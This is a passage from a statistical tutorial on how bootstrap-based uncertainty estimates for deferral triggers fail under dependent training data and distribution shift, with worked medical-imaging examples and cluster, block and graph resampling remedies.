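Resampling one measurement at a time keeps γ(0) and loses all the other terms. In the new dataset, the value next to X₁ is a random pick from the whole series, so neighbours have no covariance and the bootstrap gives 1.25 instead of 2.25. According to Politis (2003), in *The Impact of Bootstrap Methods on Time Series Analysis*, Singh (1981) quickly recognised this failure in *On the Asymptotic Accuracy of Efron's Bootstrap*.

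The bootstrap's standard deviation is then 25% too small, and a nominal 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only about 86% of the time. Unlike the bootstrap's usual small-sample errors, this one does not fade as data accumulate, because the true variance and the bootstrap variance both shrink in proportion to 1/n and their ratio stays the same.

Dependence can also make the spread too wide. If each measurement were eᵢ − 0.5eᵢ₊₁, the correct figure would be 0.25 and the bootstrap would still give 1.25. But training data for AI systems more often contain near-repeats, which make the spread too narrow.

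### A hundred patients with ten photographs each

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 photographs, ten from each of 100 patients. Some quantity measured on each photograph, such as the width of a blood vessel, has variance σ². Its correlation is 0.5 between two photographs of the same patient and zero between photographs of different patients. The variance of the overall mean is

σ²/1,000 × (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 5.5 × σ²/1,000

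because each photograph is correlated with nine others. Resampling photographs gives only σ²/1,000. It understates the variance 5.5 times and the standard deviation 2.3 times, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean about 60% of the time. The 1,000 photographs carry as much information about the mean as 182 independent ones.

Taking more photographs of the same patients makes the bootstrap's error worse. With 100 photographs of each patient, the dataset would contain as much information as 198 independent photographs, but the bootstrap would treat it as 10,000 independent ones. Interval coverage would fall to 22%.

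The same problem affects each replicate's training data. A resample of 1,000 photographs omits any given photograph about 37% of the time, but it omits all ten photographs of a given patient only about once in 23,000 resamples. Almost every replicate is therefore trained on every patient, so disagreement among replicates can't show how much the model depends on which patients the hospital happened to recruit. A type of lesion that appears in three photographs is missing from about 5% of resamples. If all three photographs show the same patient, it should be missing from 37%, because the dataset contains only one independent example of it.

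Many other kinds of training data have this structure. A few heavy users may write most of the messages in a chat log, a text collection may hold dozens of near-copies of one page, and consecutive video frames are almost identical. When a language model works as an agent, taking a series of actions to finish a task, the steps of one run share the same task and early mistakes. Labels collected through a deployed trigger are also dependent, because earlier models determine which cases people see.

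Some recent AI safety papers allow for dependence between examples when they report results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) resamples groups of related results instead of single ones. For some comparisons, the separate judgments of the 670 generated answers per condition were no longer available, so the paper computed the interval as if there were 52 answers, one for each prompt. This makes the interval more than three times as wide as it would be if all 670 answers were treated as independent. The choice is cautious because it assumes that further answers to the same prompt add no information.

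### Rankings and absolute thresholds

The harm from understated spread depends on how the developer sets the trigger's threshold. If dependence shrinks every case's spread by the same factor, a trigger that defers the 15% of cases with the highest spread still defers the same cases. A threshold chosen from a risk-coverage curve also still works, because the scores on held-out cases shrink along with those in deployment.

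A fixed threshold for review loses its meaning when the bootstrap treats photographs of the same patient as independent. For example, suppose the system labels a photograph healthy, with an average disease probability of 0.40. If the correct standard deviation is 0.15 and the predictions are roughly normal, a doctor who knew the true probability would avoid 0.045 wrong decisions on average. That justifies a review if the doctor's time is valued at 0.03 wrong decisions. Resampling single photographs from the 100 patients would shrink the standard deviation to 0.064 and the estimated gain to 0.003, so the system would keep the case. The abstention rule of Cooper and colleagues, which requires 75% of pairs of models to agree, would also keep it, because agreement would rise from 62% to 89%.

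*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty in networks trained to predict the energy of carbon structures and the forces on their atoms. One used 100 bootstrap replicates, and the others used ensembles of the same size built with dropout, different random seeds, or copies saved during a single training run. On held-out data similar to the training data, the bootstrap spread had the strongest correlation of the four methods with the size of the error, but it was often smaller than the error, particularly for forces.

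Kurniawan and colleagues resampled whole atomic structures because the forces within one structure are correlated. But many of the structures were snapshots from the same simulations, and the researchers think this dependence probably caused the overconfidence. That is plausible, although errors shared by all the replicates would also make the spread understate the error.

The ranking itself goes wrong when some kinds of input have more dependence than others. For example, a simple model might estimate a separate disease rate for each of two appearances of the eye. As in the earlier example with spots, its mutual information is about 1/(2n) for an appearance with n independent photographs. The training data has one photograph from each of 100 patients with the common appearance and ten from each of 20 patients with the rare one. Outcomes for the same patient again have a correlation of 0.5.

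| Appearance | Photographs | Patients | Mutual information from resampling photographs (nats) | Mutual information allowing for dependence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 100 | 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Rare | 200 | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.014 |

Resampling photographs makes uncertainty look lower for the rare appearance than for the common one, when it is actually nearly three times as high. A percentile threshold can't correct this error. The pattern is likely in practice because patients with severe or unusual disease come back more often and have more photographs taken.

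Random seeds can change the ranking even if the dependence is the same everywhere, because resampling affects only the part of the spread that comes from the data. Suppose the correct data variance is 0.011 for one photograph and 0.001 for another, and the seeds add 0.001 to the first and 0.006 to the second. The totals are 0.012 and 0.007, so the first photograph should go to the doctor before the second. If resampling understates the data variance by a factor of 5.5, the totals become about 0.003 and 0.006, and the order reverses. With networks, strong dependence therefore pushes the bootstrap spread towards that of a plain deep ensemble.

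Related examples also inflate accuracy on the held-out set when some of them are in the training data. A model will look more accurate on a patient whose other photographs it was trained on than it would on a stranger. *An Introspective Comparison of Random Forest-Based Classifiers* (Karpievitch, Hill and colleagues, 2009), which deals with repeated laboratory samples from the same people, warns that ignoring such correlation can produce overoptimistic error rates. A developer who sets a threshold on these rates will defer too little, so the training and held-out data should be split by patient.

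Even then, the held-out error rate is less certain than it would be if the photographs were independent. In the earlier example, a hospital measured a 5% error rate on 1,600 accepted photographs, with a plausible range of 4% to 6%. If the photographs came from 200 patients with eight each, and the errors for one patient had a correlation of 0.5, the range would be about 3% to 7%.

### Resampling whole patients

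The cluster bootstrap draws groups of related examples in place of single ones. For the 100 patients, it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 patients with replacement.
2. Include all the photographs of each patient drawn. If a patient comes up twice, include the photographs twice.
3. Train a replicate on the result, repeating every step that uses the training data.
4. Repeat B times.

Resampling whole patients restores the lost covariance, because all photographs of one patient enter or leave the sample together. For the mean in the example, it recovers the factor of 5.5 almost exactly. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives the theoretical reason, using data with several related observations for each agent run. If all the observations from one run count as a single item, the items are iid, and the standard proof for the bootstrap applies.

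*Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026), a tutorial on analyzing medical records, explains that each repeated draw of a person needs a new identifier, or later steps may merge the copies into one person. When training a network, if a replicate sets some patients aside to decide when to stop training, the original identifier is also needed to keep all copies of a patient on the same side of that split.

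The right group to resample depends on how the data arose. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) distinguishes three schemes, using students in schools as its example. The first resamples both schools and students, and applies when both are random samples. The second applies when the schools are fixed, and resamples only the students within each one. The third resamples whole schools and keeps their students together. A screening system will be used on new patients, so the patients need to vary between its bootstrap replicates. A wearable monitor that will only ever serve its current 100 users could resample the recordings within each user.

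A dataset can also have several levels. Suppose the 100 patients come from three hospitals, each with its own camera. Resampling patients leaves all three hospitals in practically every replicate, so the spread across replicates is a poor guide to how the model would perform at a fourth. Resampling whole hospitals would address that, but there are only 27 equally likely ways to draw three hospitals with replacement, and in three of them all the data come from a single hospital. Three hospitals provide little information about hospitals in general, whichever resampling scheme is used.

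Groups of very different sizes cause another problem. Each resample has a fixed number of groups, but *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) points out that the number of examples can vary greatly, because the largest groups may appear too often or not at all. If one user in a chat log wrote 5,000 messages and 500 others wrote ten each, a resample of users has about 5,000 messages when the heavy user is absent, which happens 37% of the time, and about 15,000 when that user appears twice. The replicates will then differ mostly in whether they imitate that user. These differences are real, since half the data came from one person, but they make the estimate very noisy.

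*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) studies the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every group and randomly flips the sign of its contribution. In the extreme case where the group totals have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite, this method gives the wrong distribution however many groups there are. Resampling whole groups does not solve the problem. Politis notes that for a mean, the bootstrap essentially works only if the estimate is normally distributed in large samples, and such heavy tails prevent this.

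Near-copies of text usually have no identifier, so the developer has to find them first, for example by comparing overlapping phrases, and then either remove the extra copies or treat each set of copies as one group. Rubin's random weights need the same correction as Efron's counts. All the photographs of one patient should share a weight, because giving each photograph an independent weight makes the covariance terms disappear, as in ordinary resampling.

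Resampling patients can make a neural network less accurate, because each replicate omits about 37% of the patients, whereas ordinary resampling would include at least one photograph of nearly all of them. This is another reason to make predictions with a model trained on all the data and use the replicates only to estimate the spread. Accuracy doesn't always suffer, though. In *Ensemble classification of paired data*, Adler, Brenning and colleagues (2011) classified glaucoma using both eyes of patients and healthy people. Resampling subjects instead of eyes reduced the misclassification rate of their averaged classifiers, possibly because averaging helps more when the models differ more.

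### Moving blocks

A video or a sensor log may have no natural groups, because each observation is related to its neighbours and the relation fades gradually. The moving block bootstrap, which Künsch introduced in 1989 and Liu and Singh developed independently, resamples stretches of the series:

1. Choose a block length l.
2. List every run of l consecutive observations. A series of n observations has n − l + 1 of them, and they overlap.
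3. Draw about n/l runs with replacement and join them into a new series.
4. Train a replicate on it, and repeat B times.

The block bootstrap keeps neighbouring observations together inside each block, so their covariance is lost only where blocks join. For the series at the start of this section, where the correct value is 2.25, it gives 2.25 − 1/l for blocks of length l. This is 1.25 for single observations, 1.75 for blocks of two and 2.15 for blocks of ten.

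Longer blocks keep more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to draw. With 1,000 observations and blocks of 200, each replicate has only five blocks, and the estimated variance becomes very noisy. The theory therefore requires the block length l to grow with the dataset while l/n shrinks towards zero. Setting l to the cube root of n meets both conditions, giving blocks of 10 for 1,000 observations and 100 for a million. The best length for a given dataset depends on how quickly its dependence fades, which the developer has to estimate from the same data.

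In *Random Forests for Time Series* (2023), Goehry, Yan and colleagues applied block methods to forecasts of electricity use. Resampling single hours destroyed the daily pattern in the data, while 24-hour blocks preserved it. The order of training examples doesn't affect a decision tree or most image classifiers, so the joins between blocks cause no problem. Blocks matter because they determine which hours enter or leave a tree's training set together. The researchers wanted better forecasts and did not test whether disagreement among the trees became a better measure of uncertainty.

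Block methods replace independence with two weaker assumptions, stationarity and weak dependence. Stationarity means that the joint distribution of any stretch of the series is the same wherever the stretch begins. Weak dependence means that observations far enough apart are nearly independent.

The stationarity assumption can be relaxed slightly. For seasonal data, Politis recommends blocks that all start at the same point in the seasonal cycle and span a whole number of cycles. If the series changes slowly, each block can be replaced with one from a nearby time. *The Bootstrap of the Mean for Dependent Heterogeneous Arrays* proves that moving blocks still give the right variance for a mean under some forms of changing variance and dependence. Sudden changes are a more serious problem. If a factory replaced its sensor in June, a replicate may mix blocks from both sensors in an order and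 a proportion that never occurred.

The assumption of weak dependence fails when observations stay related no matter how far apart they are. *A Simple and Effective Random Forest Modelling for Nonlinear Time Series Data* (2025) warns that block resampling can disrupt the structure of a series with long-run dependence, and proposes training each tree on the original series with random weights. This keeps the series in order, but it can't add information about influences that never varied in the data. For example, if one camera took every photograph in a dataset, they all share that camera's quirks, and no block length will make the replicates differ in this respect.

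### Linked data

Items in a network, such as accounts that follow each other, may not fall into separate groups or have an order in time. A model that classifies accounts as genuine or fake uses each account's features and links, so every account is part of the evidence about others, and the dataset is in effect a single observation of a large graph.

Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, resample the links. Their method keeps the nodes (here, the accounts), their features and their labels, and builds new graphs as follows:

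1. For each node, find the 20 nodes most similar to it.
2. Estimate the probability of a link from node i to node j as the share of i's 20 similar nodes that link to j. Do the same from j to i, and average the two.
3. Draw a new graph by deciding separately for each pair of nodes whether to link them, with the estimated probability.
4. Train several networks with different random seeds on the new graph, and repeat.

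If 6 of the 20 nodes most similar to i link to j, and 8 of the 20 most similar to j link to i, the estimated probability of a link between i and j is 0.35. It then appears in about 35% of the new graphs, whether or not it exists in the original.

The researchers trained 100 networks, using four seeds on each of 25 resampled graphs. They tested whether uncertainty falls as the graph grows, as epistemic uncertainty should. On artificial graphs that grew from 500 to 10,000 nodes, average mutual information fell by 94%, 91% and 61% for three types of network. Ensembles of ten networks that differed only in their seeds showed no consistent fall. Resampling and seeds contributed comparable amounts to the uncertainty, whereas seeds contributed most of it in all four of Jain and Bates's tasks.

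These results are encouraging, but they come from conditions that suit the method. Meneghini and colleagues generated the graphs and found similar nodes using the hidden positions that determine the links. With real data, similarity has to be judged from the observed links. The network type that had shown the 61% drop in uncertainty showed a smaller, unsteady drop on a second type of artificial graph. The spread also leaves out uncertainty from the labels and features, because these never change. The researchers do not prove that the method works in general, and a fall in average uncertainty doesn't show that the score would identify which decisions are wrong.

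### Independent examples from different distributions

Examples can also be independent without being identically distributed, which is often less harmful. *Bootstrap Procedures under some Non-I.I.D. Models* (Liu, 1988) proved that Efron's ordinary bootstrap remains valid for certain symmetric estimates of a centre when the observations are independent and their distributions have essentially the same centre.

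The bootstrap can estimate the variance of a mean even when some readings are noisier than others. Suppose half of the readings of a quantity come from a precise instrument with variance 1 and half from a crude one with variance 9. The variance of the mean of n readings is then 5/n, where 5 is the average of the two variances. Resampling all the readings together, without tracking which instrument produced each one, also gives about 5/n, because the pooled readings have a variance of about 5.

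This agreement no longer holds when the instruments have different centres. Suppose both have variance 1, but one reads 4 units higher than the other on average. Each centre is then 2 units from the pooled mean, so the pooled variance is 1 + 2² = 5. If half the readings always come from each instrument, the true variance of the mean is 1/n. The bootstrap overstates it five times because it treats a fixed difference between instruments as random noise. The mean itself lies halfway between the two centres and may be wrong for both instruments.

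*Consistency of the OLS Bootstrap for Independently but Not-Identically Distributed Data* (2025) extends this line of work to linear regression. It shows that resampling whole groups of examples still gives the right distribution for the fitted coefficients when the groups differ so much that their average properties never converge. The groups must be independent of each other and share the same coefficients. Hospitals with different mixes of patients could meet these conditions, but a hospital that changed its grading standard halfway through collecting its labels would not, because the same eye would get different labels before and after the change.

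## What the spread shows and misses when deployed data change

When related training examples make the bootstrap spread too narrow, resampling whole patients can correct it, but this doesn't account for changes in the deployed data. The replicates stay fixed after training, so they give a new photograph the same predictions regardless of what has changed in the clinic since deployment. The harm depends on what has changed. A different mix of familiar patients is the easiest change to handle, and a change in the relation between photograph and diagnosis is the hardest.

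### A new mix of familiar patients

Suppose a clinic's patients fall into two groups. The replicates agree closely on group A, so the trigger never fires, and the model gets 2% of these cases wrong. They agree less on group B, so the trigger defers half of these cases, and the model gets 15% of the rest wrong. The clinic then starts serving another district, and group B grows from 10% of patients to 50%.

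| | 90% A, 10% B | 50% A, 50% B |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 5% | 25% |
| Accepted from group A | 90% | 50% |
| Accepted from group B | 5% | 25% |
| Error rate among accepted cases | 2.7% | 6.3% |

Each photograph, including those from group B, gets the same spread as before, and that spread still goes with the same chance of error. But the clinic chose its threshold for the old mix, so if it promised at most 5% errors among accepted cases, it now breaks that promise.

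The clinic at least gets a warning, because its doctors suddenly have five times as many photographs to read. A trigger that always defers the 5% of cases with the highest scores would give no warning. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of the photographs in the high-spread half of group B. With deferral fixed at 5%, the system accepts four fifths of those photographs, and the error rate among accepted cases rises to 13.4%.

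Because only the mix of groups has changed, the developer can estimate the new error rate from old labels by weighting each held-out case from group A by 0.56 (50/90) and each from group B by 5 (50/10). The estimate is imprecise if few held-out cases come from group B. With 50 accepted cases from group B, a measured error rate of 15% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

An average over all cases can also hide how poorly the intervals perform in some subgroups. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests twelve ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. In the milder test, the deployed cases overlapped with the training data but came more often from one end of the range. A deep ensemble's intervals contained the truth 91% of the time on average, but only 81%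 of the time in the worst subgroup.

Resampling doesn't expose the replicates to such a change. If 10% of 1,000 training photographs come from group B, the share in a resample has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so practically no resample comes near 50%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes an "inverse bootstrap", which uses the unlikely subsamples that differ from the original data to simulate possible shifts during training. Its theory guarantees that, with enough subsamples, at least one will probably resemble the deployed data, but it doesn't identify which one. The subsamples also contain only inputs the developer already has.

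### Inputs outside the training data

Suppose a developer fits a straight line to 100 points. Their inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and all lie below 3, and the noise in the outcomes has a standard deviation of 1. If the developer refits the line on resamples, the standard deviation of its predictions at input x is about

√((1 + x²)/100).

The spread is 0.10 at x = 0 and 0.51 at the unfamiliar input, x = 5. The refitted lines nearly agree in the middle of the data and diverge farther out, because a small difference in slope changes the prediction more as distance from the middle grows. A deferral trigger needs the spread to be larger at unfamiliar inputs, as it is here.

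If the true relation continues as a straight line, 0.51 is also the right size. Jain and Bates's theorem for classifiers also covers inputs far from the training data, but only when the sample is large and the model is correctly specified.

Now suppose the true line rises with a slope of 1 and goes flat at x = 3. At x = 5 the model predicts about 5, but the true value is 3. The error of 2 is about four times the spread. With 10,000 training points from the same range, the spread would fall to 0.05 but the error would still be 2, about forty times the spread. No training point lies beyond the bend, so no resample reflects it.

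A decision tree divides the inputs into ranges and predicts a constant in each, and the last range has no upper end. Beyond the largest training input, each replicate's prediction is therefore constant, so the spread is the same at x = 300 as at x = 4.

For a classifier, the spread can shrink with distance from the training data. Suppose a logistic regression multiplies x by a slope to get the log-odds, and the replicates' slopes average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. At x = 1, the replicates' probabilities average about 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.03. At x = 5, the log-odds are mostly between 7 and 13, so nearly every replicate gives a probability above 0.999, and the standard deviation is below 0.001. The mutual information falls too. A trigger based on either score would defer the familiar input before the unfamiliar one. Neural networks built from rectified linear units,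 a very common design, can behave the same way because they continue in a straight line far from their training data.

With a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model with a prior over whole curves, the bootstrap spread can shrink while the posterior variance grows. Far from the data, the posterior mean returns to the prior mean, and the posterior variance grows back to the prior variance. If a developer refits the process on resamples and compares the means, every replicate returns to the same fixed prior mean, so the bootstrap spread falls to zero where the posterior is widest. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) puts a Gaussian process in each leaf of a decision tree, so that uncertainty grows outside the data instead of staying constant. This growth is a reasonable precaution, but its size comes from the prior, not from evidence about the new region.

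Lawal and colleagues show these ways of extrapolating in models trained to predict the heating needs of buildings with a glazing ratio of up to 25%, then applied to buildings with 40%. The observed average at 40% was 25.4 kWh per square metre. Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. A deep ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5, while a Gaussian process reversed it and predicted 21.9, with a wider interval. The nominal 95% intervals from a random forest contained the true value only 2% of the time. None of these methods uses the bootstrap spread as its score, but bootstrap replicates of the same models would extrapolate in the same ways.

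Outside the training data, the spread mainly reflects how the model family extrapolates. Developers usually choose a family by how well it fits the training data, which is a poor guide to how it extrapolates. When Lawal and colleagues tuned their models on training data, the improvement on validation cases had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the improvement on new cases of the same kind. For cases from the most severe shifts, the correlation was 0.04.

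### A disease that becomes more common

Under label shift, the proportions of healthy and diseased eyes change, but each group looks the same as before. Suppose a new referral rule raises the share of diseased eyes from 10% to 30%. The overall odds of disease rise from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of 3.86. By Bayes' rule, the odds for every photograph rise by the same factor. If a photograph's correct probability of disease was 0.30, its odds rise from 0.43 to 1.65, and the correct probability becomes 0.62.

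The replicates still all predict about 0.30. The system labels the eye healthy, but that label is now wrong 62% of the time, up from 30%. The spread can't show this because all the replicates learned the outdated disease rate from the same training set.

Correcting the probabilities can also change which replicates disagree. If two replicates give an eye disease probabilities of 0.15 and 0.25, both label it healthy. After the correction, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.56, and only the first replicate still labels it healthy. A developer who corrects the average prediction should therefore also recompute the spread from the corrected replicates.

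This correction is right only if the change is label shift, which the photographs alone can't establish. Suppose 60% of diseased eyes and 10% of healthy eyes in the training data have a certain spot. If 10% of eyes are diseased, 15% of photographs show the spot. After deployment, that share rises to 25%. Disease may have become more common, or the clinic may now see more people with spots, while an eye with a spot is as likely to be diseased as before.

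| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a spot | 25% | 25% |
| Disease rate among eyes with a spot | 40% | 72% |
| Disease rate among eyes without a spot | 5% | 16% |
| Disease rate overall | 13.5% | 30% |

If a model relies only on the spot, it labels every eye healthy, because both disease rates were below 50% in training. Its error rate is now either 13.5% or 30%. Both columns use the same photographs, so the replicates' predictions and the deferral rate don't differ between them.

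*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with two bell curves and proves that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) describes the usual solution, which is to choose one of the assumptions in advance. That choice has to be based on knowledge of the clinic, such as whether the referral rule changed.

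### A change in what the photograph means

A bootstrap trigger can't respond to pure concept shift, where only the correct labels change, as a short proof shows. Let p(x) be the input distribution, t the threshold and ŷ(x) the model's label.

1. Training fixes the replicates. The score u(x) is a function of their predictions on x, so it depends only on x and the training data.
2. The deferral rate is the probability that u(x) > t, which is ∫ 1[u(x) > t] p(x) dx. The symbol 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.
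3. Concept shift replaces p(y|x) with q(y|x) and leaves p(x) alone. The integral contains no y, so the deferral rate stays the same.
4. The error rate among accepted cases is ∫ 1[u(x) ≤ t] q(y ≠ ŷ(x)|x) p(x) dx, divided by the share of cases accepted. This does contain q. Since q can be anything, the error rate can take any value from 0% to 100% while the deferral rate stays where it was.

The argument applies to every statistic a monitor could compute from inputs and predictions, including average confidence and the histogram of spreads. These statistics still fluctuate from day to day, but no more than before the shift.

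Suppose the model is right on 90% of accepted cases, and then the correct labels of a random 30% of those cases flip. The model is still right on the 63% of cases where it was right and the label stayed the same, and it becomes right on the 3% where it was wrong and the label flipped. Accuracy falls to 66%, but the scores stay the same.

Deferring more cases wouldn't help much against random flips, because a doctor can't predict them from the photograph either. It would help with a systematic change, such as a new guideline that counts certain mild signs as disease. A doctor who has read the guideline can grade those photographs correctly, but the model gets them wrong and the trigger sends her no more of them than before.

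*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms the proof in an evaluation of monitoring for automated risk decisions. Pure concept shift changed none of the monitored quantities in any time window in either domain tested. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise concludes that, without labels, a monitor can detect only changes that affect the inputs.

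Detecting a change in the data is also easier than measuring how much it harms accuracy. Garg and colleagues assume that a developer knows the training distribution perfectly, labels included, and the exact distribution of the deployed inputs. They prove that the developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the deployed data if and only if a further assumption fixes how outcomes relate to inputs in that data. No single method therefore works for every kind of shift. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about choosing which features a classifier should rely on. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about sets of possible labels that should contain the right one at a guaranteed rate for every class.

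These theorems don't rule out useful estimates for some kinds of shift, and Garg and colleagues themselves propose a method. They choose a confidence level so that the share of held-out cases above it equals the model's accuracy, then use the share of deployed cases above that level to estimate the new accuracy. Across image and language benchmarks, their estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. In the example with flipped labels, however, the estimate would still be 90%, because the model's confidence on the deployed cases hasn't changed.

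### Errors that all the replicates share

Replicates can share an error even when the deployed data match the training data, as straight lines fitted to a curve do. The average squared error of a prediction, compared with the observed outcome, has three parts:

noise + bias² + variance.

Variance is how much predictions differ between training runs, and bias is how far their average is from the truth. The bootstrap spread estimates only the variance. For the straight line at x = 5, the variance is 0.26 and the squared bias is 4, so the spread accounts for 6% of the error that a better model could remove.

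Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete for reasons like this. They distinguish five sources:

- **Approximation error:** the gap between the truth and the best model of the chosen type.
- **Estimation bias:** the systematic gap between that best model and the average trained one, which limited data and techniques against overfitting cause.
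- **Data uncertainty:** the variation that resampling is meant to measure.
- **Procedural uncertainty:** the variation from random seeds and other randomness in training.
- **Distributional uncertainty:** distribution shift between training and deployment.

Bootstrap replicates with separate seeds address only data and procedural uncertainty.

Jiménez and colleagues used an artificial regression problem to test how well existing methods capture even the variance. The true curve oscillates quickly on the left of the input range, where the data have almost no noise, and is simple on the right, where the data are noisy. Because they knew the true distribution, they could draw 20 fresh datasets, train 10 networks with different seeds on each, and use the variance across all 200 networks as the reference. They also built a reference from 1.2 million New York taxi trip records by splitting them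 into 100 separate parts and training five networks on each.

| Problem | Training examples | Reference variance | Bootstrap variance | Deep ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | 100 | 0.041 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Artificial curve | 500 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Taxi trips | About 12,000 | 0.0129 | 0.0082 | 0.0083 |

The bootstrap variance was too small by factors of about 7, 4 and 1.6. Jiménez and colleagues point out that the bootstrap can draw only on the observed data. A resample of 100 points can't contain an oscillation that fell between them, but a fresh dataset might.

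The exact factors are somewhat uncertain because the bootstrap results on the artificial curve varied widely from run to run and each replicate used a resample only 60% as large as the training set. If the researchers drew the resamples with replacement, their smaller size should have widened the spread, so it wouldn't explain the shortfall.

Bias also distorts the estimate of noise. A network that predicts both a mean and a noise variance learns the variance from how far outcomes fall from its predicted mean. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the predicted mean is off by 0.5, the network learns a noise variance of about 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26, which includes its own error as aleatoric uncertainty. On the left of the artificial curve, a deep ensemble estimated high noise and low epistemic uncertainty, although there was almost no noise and the predictions were wrong.

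A trigger based on total uncertainty could still defer such a case, because the noise estimate includes the error, whereas one based on the spread alone would probably accept it. This is another reason to prefer total entropy when the doctor can order a better test. But the network can learn this inflated noise only where it has training data, so total uncertainty doesn't provide this protection for unfamiliar inputs.

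Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. This is a sensible working rule for neural networks, but it doesn't always hold. In El Karoui and Purdom's linear regressions, bootstrap variances were up to three times too large, and two of the Bayesian methods that Jiménez and colleagues tested greatly overstated the variance.

### Whether a useful order is enough

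Arguably, a trigger doesn't need a complete estimate of uncertainty. It only needs a score that ranks wrong decisions above right ones, and underestimating every score by the same factor doesn't change the ranking.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) corrupted ImageNet photographs more and more severely, until the classifier's accuracy fell below 25%. The probability that a wrong prediction got a higher uncertainty score than a right one stayed almost constant. Lawal and colleagues found something similar in regression. Under their most severe shifts, the median rank correlation between a deep ensemble's interval width and its error was 0.65, although its 95% intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time.

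Ranking cases well by uncertainty doesn't guarantee a low error rate. If only 25% of predictions are right and the system accepts half of all cases, at least half of the accepted cases will be wrong, even if the ranking is perfect. The four kinds of shift also differ in how much of the ranking they preserve.

When the mix of patients changes, the spread remains just as useful for choosing which photographs to send to doctors. The model is still most likely to get the high-spread photographs from group B wrong. The clinic only has to choose a new threshold or find more doctors.

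Whether the spread flags unfamiliar inputs depends on the model. The straight line's spread does, even though it is only a quarter of the line's error. If the training inputs are roughly normal and the trigger defers the 5% with the highest spread, the threshold is about 0.22, and the spread at x = 5 is 0.51. With 10,000 training points, both numbers shrink tenfold and the trigger still fires. The decision tree gives all distant inputs the same spread, so the spread is no higher for an extremely unfamiliar input than for a slightly unfamiliar one. The logistic regression gives the distant input a lower spread than the familiar one, so the trigger would defer the familiar one first.

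Label shift can reverse which of two familiar cases is more likely to be misclassified. Suppose the model gives one eye a disease probability of 0.52 and another 0.30. It labels the first diseased and the second healthy, with chances of error of 48% and 30%, so total entropy correctly ranks the first eye higher. When disease becomes three times as common, the correct probabilities rise to 0.81 and 0.62. The chances of error are now 19% and 62%, but the scores still rank the first eye higher.

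Under concept shift, whether the spread still ranks cases by their chance of error depends on which labels change. If 30% of labels flip at random, a chance of error e becomes 0.3 + 0.4e. The ranking by chance of error stays the same, but even a case the model was certain to get right now has a 30% chance of being wrong. If a new guideline reclassifies cases with mild signs, which the replicates confidently agree are healthy, those cases become the most likely to be wrong but still have the lowest uncertainty scores.

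The reply therefore answers much of Jiménez and colleagues' objection when the deployed inputs resemble the training data and the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. It is weakest where the model has become wrong but is still confident and its predictions vary little across bootstrap resamples, because the trigger ranks those cases last for human review.

### Many small shifts at once

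Each of the four cases involves one large change, but populations also differ in many small ways, such as who turns up for screening or how carefully staff take the photographs. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, split the error of an estimate into sampling uncertainty, which is the gap between the estimate and the true value in the population that supplied the data, and distributional uncertainty, which is the gap between that population and the one of interest. They describe bootstrapping as a way to measure stability under sampling only.

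An estimate can have very little sampling uncertainty and still change sign under a small shift in the population. Suppose a million measurements have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The bootstrap standard deviation of the mean is 0.001, so the mean is 100 standard errors above zero. But lowering the population mean by just over a tenth of a standard deviation would make it negative. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) measures this fragility on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the smallest shift that would change the sign. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. This example scores 0.995 if the measurements are normally distributed.

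The s-value describes the worst case. To estimate a typical shift, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann assume that the data come from a randomly perturbed copy of the population of interest, in which each small region has become slightly more or less likely. The variance of an average over n examples is then

δ²/n × variance of one example,

where δ is 1 if there is no perturbation and grows with its strength. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and δ = 2, the usual formula gave a variance of 0.00094, about four times too small. The bootstrap would make the same mistake, because all 1,000 observations come from the same perturbed distribution. Differences among them can't show how far that distribution is from the intended one.

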